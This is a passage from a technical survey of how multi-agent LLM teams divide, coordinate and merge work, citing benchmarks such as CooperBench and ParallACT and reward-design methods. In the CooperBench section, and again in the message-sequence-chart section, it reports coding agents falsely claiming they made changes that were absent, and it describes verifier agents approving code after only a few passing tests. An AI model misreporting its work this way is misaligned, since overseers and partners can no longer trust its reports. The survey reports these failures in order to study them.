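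The ratio $T_1/T_\infty$ is the largest speedup any number of agents can achieve. Here it is 3, and three agents are enough to reach it, finishing in 4 hours. The chain also determines which mistakes cause delay. If an agent has to convert the records again, the job takes at least 5 hours, but four agents on the best schedule can redo a bad help page without finishing later.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the finishing time depends only on the longest path through the graph, while the cost adds up over every node. An orchestrator could therefore give the help pages to a cheaper, slower model without delaying the task, as long as the pages are ready by the time the chain finishes.

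### When another agent slows the team

These bounds leave out the time agents spend keeping each other informed. Suppose this costs the team c hours for every pair of agents. A team of p agents has p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so on the best schedule the job takes

$$T(p) = \max\left(\frac{12}{p},\ 4\right) + c\,\frac{p(p-1)}{2}$$

With c at a quarter of an hour, a third agent helps and a fourth does harm.

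| Agents | Hours of work | Hours of communication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.75 | 7.75 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Nine agents are slower than one. If each pair added a full hour, even a third agent would save no time, since two agents and three would both need 7 hours.

Until the critical path becomes the limit, going from p agents to p + 1 saves $T_1/(p(p+1))$ hours of work and adds cp hours of communication. The extra agent is therefore worth adding only if $T_1 > c\,p^2(p+1)$. The right-hand side grows roughly as the cube of p, so a job has to be about eight times as large to justify twice as many agents. An orchestrator eases this requirement because each new worker adds only one link, but the orchestrator has to read everything that arrives over all the links.

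Parallel agents use extra tokens even when they never exchange a message, because each has to learn the project's conventions separately. *SquidAgent* (2026) calls this re-exploration. A single agent that does all the subtasks learns the conventions only once. Suppose that learning the project takes 20,000 tokens and each of four subtasks takes 10,000. A single agent uses 60,000 tokens and four parallel agents use 120,000, although they finish in about half the time. (This somewhat favors the single agent, because it leaves out the tokens needed to carry its growing history.) *SquidAgent* goes through the task graph layer by layer and uses a rule of this kind, based on token use, to decide whether to run each layer in parallel.

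A planner can also reduce both kinds of overhead by cutting the graph in a better place. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) describes Co-Coder, a system that uses the dependencies in a software project to decide which agent gets which part and in what order the agents work. It weighs the communication a cut would cause against the computation it would spread out. On two sets of programming projects, Co-Coder was up to 2.10 times as fast and passed more tests. The largest gains came on the projects with the most dependencies, where parallel work is harder but a careless cut also does more damage.

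### Announcing, bidding and awarding

Once a job has parts, each part needs an agent. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed that agents settle this by negotiation, and demonstrated the idea on a network of sensors. The protocol has four steps:

1. *Announce.* An agent with a task to give away, called the manager, broadcasts a description of it.
2. *Bid.* Each of the other agents decides whether it could do the task and, if so, sends an offer.
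3. *Award.* The manager compares the offers and gives the task to one of the bidders, now the contractor.
4. *Report.* The contractor does the work and sends back the result, or lets the manager know that it can't finish.

Any agent can be a manager or a contractor, and a contractor can in turn split its own task and announce the parts. Smith's *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980) describes the process as mutual selection, because bidders choose which tasks to bid on and the manager chooses among the bidders. No agent needs to know what all the others can do.

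Awarding tasks one at a time can still give a poor division of labour. Suppose agent X needs 4 hours for an interface job and 3 for a database job, while agent Y needs 5 and 9. The manager announces the interface job first, and X wins it. X is then busy for the first 4 hours, so it offers to finish the database job after 7. Y offers 9, so X wins again and Y does nothing. If Y had taken the interface job and X the database job, both would have been finished after 5 hours instead of 7.

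*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the protocol to language-model agents, whose bids state an estimated time, a level of confidence and the resources they need. Its sample program gives them ten seconds to answer. *COALESCE* (2025) explains that such bids are hard to compare because agents' skills are hard to quantify and the same agent may succeed at a task one time and fail the next. Suppose one agent needs 10,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another needs 15,000 and succeeds nine times out of ten. If the manager notices failures and has the same agent try again, the first agent uses an average of 20,000 tokens per success and the second about 16,700, so a manager who compares only the token counts in the bids picks the wrong agent. An agent's stated confidence helps only if it matches how often the agent succeeds, which the manager can learn only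 from the agent's record.

The original protocol also has no penalty for a contractor that backs out. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed a penalty fee that both sides agree on beforehand.

### The orchestrator and its alternatives

In most current teams, an orchestrator assigns the parts without bidding. If all the workers run the same model, there is little to distinguish their bids. The brief that the orchestrator writes for each worker matters more than bidding, because the worker starts with no other context.

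Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) compares this design with four others. In the table, a subagent is a worker that the lead agent starts for one job and that stops once it returns a result.

| Pattern | How work moves | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generator-verifier | One agent writes a draft, and another accepts it or returns it with comments | With vague criteria, the verifier approves everything |
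| Orchestrator-subagent | A lead agent hands out short jobs and combines the results | One subagent's discovery reaches another only through the lead agent |
| Agent teams | Long-lived workers take jobs from a shared queue | Workers can't easily see each other's changes, which may clash |
| Message bus | Agents publish events, and a router passes them to subscribers | If the router drops an event, nothing happens and nobody notices |
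| Shared state | Agents read and write a common store without a coordinator | Agents duplicate work or keep replying to each other |

Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator in most cases and changing the design only where it causes trouble. Its example is a code review in which separate subagents check security, test coverage, style and architecture. The task graph connects the four checks only at the final report. But if the security agent finds a flaw in how users log in, the architecture agent may need that information. The plan left out this dependency, so the orchestrator has to notice it and pass the finding on. Anthropic reports that details often get lost after a few handoffs of this kind.

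An agent team suits longer jobs, such as moving each service in a large codebase to a new framework, because a worker that stays with one service builds up context about it. Shared state works better when each agent's findings change what the others should look for, but it needs a stopping rule, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds without new findings.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that a team of agents typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. The extra tokens go into giving several agents the same context, sending messages between them, and summarizing at each handoff. Teams also often take longer overall than a single agent, despite working in parallel, so Anthropic presents thoroughness rather than speed as the main reason to use parallel agents. These figures come from the company's own experience, not a controlled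 study, but the customer-service team that Yang and Shi tested without a token limit falls in the same range, at 5.5 times.

Much of the token use depends on how the orchestrator divides the work. Many teams divide it by type, with separate agents for planning, coding, testing and review. In an experiment with these four roles, Anthropic found that the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The testing agent lacked the context behind the coding agent's choices, so each handoff required explanations. Anthropic advises dividing work by context instead, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. Separate agents can research the Asian and European markets, or build two components with a fixed interface between them.

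Checking is an exception, because an agent can test a finished program without knowing how it was written. In the sorting example, Order can safely delegate to Test if Test only has to run existing tests, but less safely if Test must first work out what the function should do. A typical fault, even in an agent that only checks, is to approve the program after one or two tests pass. Anthropic's remedy is to instruct the agent to run the complete set and to try inputs that should fail.

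### What one can guarantee about handoffs

According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues traced 79% of the failures in more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying model. Ruling out at least some of these failures before a run begins would help, but SyncPlan, which checks each new wait for a closed loop, catches deadlocks only while the agents are working.

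*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a way to rule out deadlock in advance. A message sequence chart has a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message, so it shows the order of events for every agent. The paper introduces a small programming language for these charts. A developer uses it to write one workflow for the whole team, which specifies who sends what to whom and which agent makes each decision. Software then derives a separate program for each agent.

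In one of their examples, a planner decides whether a human should review a plan. In either case, it sends the plan to an executor, which sends its result to an orchestrator. If there is a review, the reviewer and the executor work at the same time, and the orchestrator should read the critique before the result. But the executor may finish first. An orchestrator that takes the first message to arrive would then read the result too early, and the run could no longer follow the workflow. The orchestrator also can't tell from the messages so far whether a critique is coming. The derived programs solve this by having the planner send the orchestrator its decision in an extra message.

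Extra messages are sometimes unavoidable. Suppose agent A tosses a coin until it gets tails, and agent B must take one step for each heads. Only A sees the coin, so B can't know when to stop unless A signals it after each toss.

Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs are deadlock-free, meaning the agents can still complete the workflow from any point they can reach. Whichever branch the run takes, every message one program sends has a matching receive step in another. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The guarantee doesn't require large programs, because each agent's program grows at most in proportion to the workflow's length times the number of agents.

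The guarantee covers the order of messages and whether they have the right form, such as text or a number, but not their content. In the CooperBench case, the false report that the case-sensitivity option was on would have passed every check. Bollig and colleagues also assume that every loop ends, and they leave for future work the case where a model call never returns.

They also let language models write the workflows, in an experiment that shows the difference between form and content. The models had to divide up the calculation

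$$(2-4)(2+3) + \frac{3}{3-x}$$

among three calculator agents, with x equal to 2 or 3. When x is 3, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions set the whole result to 0 in that case. Each model had five runs for each value of x, with up to eight attempts per run to write a workflow that passed the checks.

| Model | Passed the checks (of 10) | Correct result (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 6 |
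| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 passed every check on its first attempt, yet four of its ten workflows gave the wrong answer. They set only the last term to zero and returned −10, and none of them deadlocked. These models are old, and newer ones would probably make this mistake less often, but using a better model doesn't change what the checks cover.

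### Searching in parallel

What a division of labour can achieve also depends on whether the team needs one agent to succeed or all of them. If ten agents independently look for a proof and each has a 10% chance of finding it, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If ten agents each write one part of a program and each has a 90% chance of getting it right, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are right.

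In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment of the easier kind. It gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could post to a shared forum and review the others' findings. A separate agent decided which reported flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that couldn't communicate, each assigned a section of the code to search.

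With Claude Mythos Preview, the 45 communicating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The communicating agents therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the 266 were outside the core code, where the independent agents weren't allowed to search. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Its rounded figures give about 200,000 tokens per flaw for the communicating agents and 310,000 for the independent ones, so communication may still offer some advantage, but the experiment can't establish one of that size.

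Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the freedom to choose where to look. Anthropic didn't test whether independent agents with the same freedom would have done nearly as well or would all have searched the same places. The communicating agents built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, which a fixed assignment would have made harder. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the communicating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Using both methods would probably find the most flaws.

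The largest example so far comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a team of agents proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, reaches unlimited speed in finite time. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. It assigned some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches.

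People at OpenAI changed this division as results came in. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents over from other famous problems and gave them that solution. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof received ideas this way and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and writing the formal version and checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

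The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs. If each message went to a single agent, at most about one pair in 19 exchanged a message, far fewer than in a team where everyone talks to everyone. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of the run in the "millions of dollars".

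OpenAI explains how the work was split between groups, but not how 10,000 agents divided it within a single group. It also does not compare the result with that of a smaller group or a single agent. The model was new and much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the run. It is therefore unknown how much of the success came from the division of labour.

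### Building one thing together

In its other August experiment, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser, so the parts they made had to fit together. Each agent again had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared code repository. The groups had 12 hours. Anthropic tried five Claude models and three sets of instructions. The simplest instructions were to form teams and work together. Another set listed the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The last set made one agent the chief executive and instructed the others to take assignments from it.

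The instructions made little difference, and the games were bad in all three versions. They didn't run at a speed suitable for people, their interfaces were hard to understand, and they were very difficult to learn.

Anthropic tracked how many pull requests (proposals to add a change to the main version of the code) the agents merged. It also measured code sharing, which is the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight on the files the agent mostly wrote itself. For example, an agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another would score 0.18.

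Results varied far more between models than between instructions. In groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged only a small fraction. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

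Identical agents can also duplicate each other's choices before they write any code. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". An award step like the one in the Contract Net would prevent this duplication, because the manager gives each job to one contractor. The chief executive could have assigned jobs this way, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did.

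Keeping agents in separate files removes most of the communication between pairs of agents, which is sensible if the parts are independent, but the parts of a game depend on each other. One agent might write a combat system in which a player's health runs from 0 to 100, and another a display built for 0 to 10. Their changes would merge without conflict, and neither of Anthropic's measures would detect the error. The games themselves are the only evidence of whether the parts fitted together, and Anthropic attributes their poor quality to the models' lack of taste.

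## Two coding agents whose changes must fit together

When two coding agents each make one small change to a program, researchers can measure directly whether the parts fit together, which Anthropic couldn't do with its fantasy games. A pair has only one payoff edge, so the shape of the network can't affect the result. Researchers test each change alone, then run both sets of tests on the merged program to check whether the changes work together. They can also have a single agent make both changes. Its success rate measures how hard the programming is without the need to coordinate, and serves as a ceiling for the pair.

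### Three ways two requests can interact

Not every pair of requests needs coordination. Mediratta and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

| Kind | Example | What happens if the agents work separately |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interacting | One agent updates a version number, and the other sets a limit on a cache | An ordinary merge gives a working program |
| Complementary | One agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, and the other writes code that expects a dictionary from it | The edits merge cleanly, but the program fails |
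| Contradictory | One agent adds an option to select fields, the other adds an option for compact output, and both put it in the same position in the function's list of inputs | The edits collide, and keeping one loses the other |

Case and Order, the two programmers in the sorting example, have "contradictory requests". The term is a little misleading, because a single program can satisfy both, for instance with a separate input for each option. The term doesn't cover principals who want things that no program could combine.

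### CooperBench

*CooperBench*, from January 2026, contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Its creators wrote 199 small features, which change 52 lines on average, and grouped them into pools. Every pair of features within a pool is a task. For each pool, they wrote one solution that includes all the features, so every task can be solved. In 77% of tasks, though, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict.

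Each agent works on its own copy of the project and sees only its own feature. The agents know that they have a partner and that their changes will be merged into one program. They can message each other at any time, and each message appears automatically in the recipient's next prompt. A task succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

| Model | One agent with both features | Two agents |
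|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The text of *CooperBench* reports a slightly lower figure, 25%, for pairs of the two best models, or about half of what one agent achieves.

A revised version of *CooperBench*, from October 2026, gives good evidence that not every pair loses this much by splitting the work. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Even on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

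*CooperBench* also compared pairs with and without the message channel and found almost no difference in success rates. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks either way, and the average over the five models was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without. Messages mainly reduced merge conflicts by helping the agents avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary merge by git, the standard version-control program, they raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. But a simple rule that keeps both sides of every conflict brought the rate to about 27% with or without messages, so it could resolve most of the conflicts that messages would have prevented.

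To find out what else went wrong, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three causes:

- *Expectation* (42%). An agent has heard what its partner is doing but carries on as if the partner's work didn't exist.
- *Commitment* (32%). An agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged program didn't contain the check. Its partner had no way to verify the report from a separate copy.
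- *Communication* (26%). The agents fail to exchange what they need. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

These percentages correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, so the order of the three causes is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that adding two particular pieces of code would cause a conflict. The other agent replied that it would add both, along with a third.

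Larger groups did worse. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is natural if every extra agent adds another feature that can fail, but this decline was steeper than independent failures would produce. If each agent independently succeeded 83% of the time, the rates would be 69%, 57% and 47%. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by embodied agents, found a much smaller decline in average success, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

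### Pairs that may not know about each other

*CooperBench* treats its agents as teammates, whereas ParallACT, a benchmark Mediratta and colleagues published in November 2026, tests agents whose principals made their requests independently. It has 155 pairs of requests, 85 contradictory and 70 complementary, from 11 open-source projects. One request in each pair comes from an existing benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, the other is new, and neither mentions the other. The researchers built 27 pairs by hand, and GPT 5.6 Sol generated the other 128.

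A benchmark like this is useful only if the two requests really do collide and a joint solution really does exist. Each contradictory pair therefore had to pass five checks:

1. The original program fails both sets of tests.
2. Each reference solution, applied alone, passes its own tests.
3. Applying the two solutions one after the other fails the combined tests.
4. Merging them with git also fails the combined tests.
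5. A separate solution, written to satisfy both requests, passes the combined tests.

A pair counted as complementary only if each reference solution failed a joint test on its own and the two passed it together. The researchers also reviewed every pair by hand.

One contradictory pair of requests concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a name is valid. The first developer wants it to reject names with non-ASCII characters and reserved words such as `True`. The second wants an option to accept dotted names such as `foo.bar`. When two agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other, one rewrote the body of the function and the other added the option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but no merge of the two worked. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the task whenever one agent had both requests or two agents took turns, but it failed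 in every parallel setting.

Mediratta and colleagues varied four things:

- *Schedule.* The agents work at the same time, or one starts from the other's finished code.
- *Visibility.* An agent may or may not know that a partner exists. When agents take turns, the second sees either just the current files or also the history of edits.
- *Channel.* Agents have no channel, a shared message file or separate inboxes. With a channel, their instructions ask them either to send messages freely or to check in with each other at fixed points.
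- *Merge rule.* For parallel work, the researchers tried joining the edits directly, merging them with git and having a small language model resolve the conflicts. A task counted as a success if any of these worked.

### What one agent could do and two could not

The table shows how often the final program satisfied both requests. Opus 4.8 ran on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The numbers in brackets are its costs relative to a single agent, measured in tokens weighted roughly by price. The last two columns are averages over six configurations, which combined two coding tools with three open-weight models and ran on all 155 pairs.

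| Setting | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) | 60% | 72% |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% (1.58) | 77% (1.18) | 46% | 59% |
| Two agents, one turn each | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents, two turns each | 50% (1.88) | 80% (1.49) | 52% | 70% |
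| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, aware but no channel | 26% (1.14) | 60% (1.21) | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, free messages | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, fixed check-ins | 22% (1.63) | 71% (1.43) | 27% | 64% |
| Parallel, fixed check-ins with inboxes | 32% (2.23) | 77% (1.39) | 28% | 64% |
| Parallel, messages and partner's request | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) | 48% | 71% |

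On contradictory pairs, the success rate fell from 62% for a single Opus 4.8 agent to 16% for two unaware agents (p < 0.001). Almost none of this drop came from worse programming. One agent's change passed its own tests in 68% of tasks, the other's did in 92%, and at least one of them did in 98%. Both changes therefore passed their own tests in 68 + 92 − 98 = 62% of tasks, which matches the single agent's success rate.

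The difference was even clearer when the agents could run tests while they worked. A single agent succeeded in 98% of contradictory tasks. In a pair where each agent could run its own tests, each change passed 98% of the time, but the merged program passed only 38%.

Most of the differences among the parallel settings are too small to interpret, because with 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points. Awareness alone did not significantly help Opus 4.8 on contradictory pairs (p = 0.18), and adding free messages or check-ins through a shared file did not improve on awareness alone. Agents that checked in through inboxes did better than unaware agents (p = 0.04), but this is one of 18 comparisons on these tasks and would not remain significant after correcting for that many. Two other results would remain significant after the correction. Agents that also had their partner's request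 did better than those with the best ordinary channel (p = 0.002), and agents that took turns did better than unaware agents (p < 0.001).

The loss on complementary pairs was smaller, from 86% to 57% (p = 0.02). In the tests reported for Opus 4.8, none of the remedies significantly changed the result compared with unaware agents. The open-weight models showed a similar pattern on both kinds of task.

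### Why working halves don't combine

Mediratta and colleagues read every failed run by Opus 4.8 in the single-agent and parallel settings. In 92% of the single-agent failures, the agent made a programming error and its code did something other than what the tests required. In 58% of the parallel failures on contradictory pairs, both halves worked but no merge could combine them, and git reported a conflict in 98% of those cases. In 53% of the parallel failures on complementary pairs, the halves merged cleanly but had mismatched names, function inputs or data shapes.

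The agents with a channel discussed the contested code in 88% of their conversations about contradictory pairs and reached a concrete agreement in 59%. They usually sent their first message before they started editing. But recipients read only 21% of the messages before making their own first edit and left about a third of them unread. Agents had to run a command to see new messages, and they did so mainly at the beginning and end of their work.

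Reading messages late can't be the whole explanation, since *CooperBench* delivered messages automatically and they still didn't raise success, although its models were older. Agreement wasn't enough either. On contradictory pairs, 61% of the ParallACT runs with a concrete agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those passed. Agreeing on what a function should look like doesn't settle who will write it. Some pairs of agents agreed on a design and then both wrote it, with different variable names or quotation marks, which git treated as competing edits. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code.

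When agents also had their partner's request, 85% of the conversations about contradictory pairs assigned the contested code to one agent, and merge conflicts fell from 65% of runs to 15%. Runs with an assigned owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest, but this comparison is weak because only about seven of the 48 conversations assigned no owner. In 15% of runs, one agent wrote both changes and the other withdrew, which works for two small changes but means the agents no longer divide the work.

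### How much a channel helps

Channels closed more of the gap between unaware agents and a single agent on complementary pairs than on contradictory ones. On contradictory pairs, the best of the four channel settings closed about a third of the gap for Opus 4.8 (from 16% to 32%, while a single agent reached 62%) and about a fifth for the open-weight models. On complementary pairs, it closed about two thirds for both. These shares somewhat overstate the benefit of channels, because the best setting was chosen after the results were known. The complementary results are also less certain, since Opus 4.8's gain narrowly misses significance (p = 0.065) and check-ins through inboxes significantly beat unaware agents in only three of the six open-weight configurations.

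This difference makes sense because two agents with complementary requests need to agree on a fact, such as whether a function returns a list, and one message can convey that. With contradictory requests, one agent also has to leave alone code that its own request requires it to change, or build on code it can't see yet. A communication channel therefore partly solves coordination on interfaces, but mostly doesn't solve it for code that both agents need to change in conflicting ways.

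It's less clear why supplying the partner's request helped so much, since an agent with an ordinary channel could have sent its own request to its partner in the first message. The two setups also differed in other ways. Agents with an ordinary channel were told only that another agent was working on "a related requirement". Agents that received their partner's request were also told that both sets of changes would be merged and that both requests had to hold afterwards, and they had a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a message. Any of these differences could explain part of the gain. Testing them separately would take little effort and would show whether better instructions could achieve most of the improvement.

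### Taking turns

On contradictory pairs, taking turns worked about as well as giving an agent its partner's request, and cost less than half as much. With the open-weight models, it even matched the single agent. The second agent doesn't need to predict what the first will do, because it can read and run the finished code.

The second agent can also delete the first agent's code. In 23% of handoffs on contradictory pairs, it removed at least half of the lines the first had added. Both requests were then met in only 26% of runs, compared with 55% otherwise. Showing the second agent the edit history doubled such overwriting, from 15% to 30% of handoffs across both kinds of task, although the researchers had expected it to help. In the transcripts, agents often seemed to mistake someone else's edits for a failed attempt at their own task, but to accept the same code as existing behaviour when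 they didn't know where it came from.

The open-weight models also did better on contradictory tasks when the agent with the original SWE-Bench Pro request went first, succeeding in 60% of them, compared with 46% when it went second. The Ansible pair suggests that this is because adding an option to a rewritten function is easier than rewriting a function without losing a newly added option.

The main objection to taking turns is the waiting. Mediratta and colleagues point out that with 100 agents, each might have to wait for 99 others. If every turn took ten minutes, the last agent would start after 16.5 hours. But only agents with a payoff edge between them need to take turns, so the waiting depends on the longest chain of such agents rather than on how many agents there are. Nobody knows these edges in advance, though, because neither agent's request reveals the other's.

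When requests contradict each other, git can detect many of the dependencies between agents after they finish, since it reported a conflict in nearly all the cases where two working halves failed to combine. Agents could therefore work in parallel, with one taking a second turn, starting from the other's code, only if git reports a conflict. ParallACT doesn't test this arrangement, but its closest test used a model with only half a billion parameters to resolve conflicts. With unaware agents, this raised success from 14% to 16% for Opus 4.8 and from 9% to 19% for the open-weight models. A full coding agent given both requests would probably do much better. This arrangement still wouldn't detect complementary changes that merge cleanly and then fail, which only a joint test can detect.

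### Newer teams

A May report from CooperBench (2026) shows a much smaller gap on the original benchmark. Pairs that shared a git repository succeeded in 51% of tasks, and a single agent in 56%. A team with a lead, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad reached 61%, and a version without the team's protocol reached 62%. Teams were slower, taking a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for one agent. An advantage of five or six points could be partly noise, but a structured team no longer seems to succeed less often than a single agent on these tasks. The lead is more like an orchestrator than an equal partner, so this result applies only where someone can put one agent in charge.

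Stanford HAI reports that the researchers behind the benchmark think training that rewards coordination can solve the problem, but better prompts cannot. In April, CooperBench posted a fine-tuned model called "cooperator" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, without any scores. The May results suggest that the agents' tools and roles also matter.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to play cooperative games, such as the two-player memory game Yokai, with partner programs written in separate runs. The programs beat earlier methods in all three versions of Yokai and exceeded a human reference score in one. These agents had two advantages that the unaware pairs in ParallACT lacked. Their instructions made playing well with an unknown partner the explicit goal, and they had two hours to try out different programs.

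## How a group of agents can be given one objective

The agents that wrote programs for cooperative games all had the same goal. Case and Order, the two programmers in the sorting example, had different goals, and neither had any reason to prefer a program that satisfied both requests.

A group has a shared objective if all its agents rank the joint outcomes the same way. Designers can try to create one by rewarding the agents for the same result in training, giving them the same instruction when they start work, or having them make a commitment to one another. These methods offer different guarantees, but none ensures that the agents will still be pursuing the same objective at the end of a long job.

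### Rewarding the whole team

Suppose three agents can each work at one of two sites, and a site yields 10 if at least one agent works there. Agents 1 and 2 choose site A and agent 3 chooses site B, so the team earns 20. The simplest training reward gives every agent the team's total. An agent can then raise its own reward only by raising everyone's.

But this reward tells an agent very little about its own part in the result. Agent 1 gets 20, and it would also have got 20 for doing nothing, since agent 2 was at site A too. Researchers call the task of working out each agent's contribution credit assignment. A *difference reward* compares the team's result with what it would have been without the agent:

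$$D_i = G(\text{all}) - G(\text{all but } i)$$

Here G is the total value of the sites that have an agent. An agent's *Shapley value* is the credit it gets for what it adds to G when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Agent 1 adds 10 if it joins before agent 2 and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 5.

| Reward | Agent 1 (site A) | Agent 2 (site A) | Agent 3 (site B) |
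|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose a third site, C, opens and is worth 4. If agent 1 moves there, agent 2 still covers site A, so the team reward rises from 20 to 24 and agent 1's difference reward rises from 0 to 4. But agent 1's Shapley value falls from 5 to 4, so an agent trained to maximize its own Shapley value would stay at site A, where it adds nothing. Shapley values always add up to the team's total, which makes them a natural way to divide credit afterwards. When used as training rewards, though, they can reward agents for joining valuable work that someone else is already doing.

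When one agent changes its action and the others don't, its team reward and its difference reward change by the same amount. The difference reward is easier to learn from, though, because it removes much of the effect of the other agents' actions. If agent 3 leaves site B as agent 1 tries site C, the team's total drops to 14 and agent 1's good move looks like a mistake, but its difference reward is still 14 − 10 = 4. Difference rewards can also mislead agents. Both agents at site A get 0, although the team needs one of them there, and if both leave for site C, the total falls to 14.

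Both calculations require knowing what the team would have achieved without some of its members. With language-model agents, finding out may require rerunning the whole task, and results vary by chance from run to run. Exact Shapley values require a result for every possible group of agents, which means 8 groups for three agents and more than a million for twenty.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects 84 papers and systems, of which 23 attach a reward or other training signal to individual agents and only two to individual messages. A message that points out a flaw in the plan may decide whether a run of 1,500 steps succeeds, but a single team reward gives it no more credit than routine messages. Among the collected methods, C3 estimates how the result would have changed without a particular message, and SHARP uses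 Shapley values to assign credit to agents. Dr. MAS scales the training signal separately for each agent, because training became unstable without this.

### Value decomposition

Agents that share a reward still have to choose their actions separately. In value decomposition, the training program learns an estimate $Q_{tot}$ of the team's future reward, and along with it a local value $Q_i$ for each agent that depends only on what that agent does and observes. When the agents later act, each takes the action with the highest local value. For this to work, the best local choices must together make up the best joint choice:

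$$\arg\max_{a} Q_{tot}(a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(a_1),\ \ldots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(a_n)\Big)$$

VDN, one of Gupta and colleagues' comparison methods, meets the condition by making $Q_{tot}$ the sum of the local values. QMIX allows any combination of the local values in which raising one never lowers the total. With either method, the agents don't have to search through all the joint actions.

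Some payoffs can't be written as a sum of local values. With only two agents and the original two sites, for example, the team earns 20 if the agents separate and 10 if they choose the same site. Agent 1 should therefore go to site A if agent 2 goes to site B, and to site B if agent 2 goes to site A. If the agents try all four combinations equally often, the team earns 15 on average whichever site an agent chooses, so the closest possible sum predicts 15 for every combination. Neither agent then has any reason to prefer a site, and if both pick at random, they choose the same one half the time.

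A small asymmetry fixes this. If agent 1 slightly prefers site A and agent 2 slightly prefers site B, their local choices earn 20, even though the local values still mispredict the payoffs. Fixed roles can supply such a preference. A payoff graph addresses the problem more directly by giving the pair its own table, but the agents then have to exchange messages before they act.

### How an instruction changes as agents pass it on

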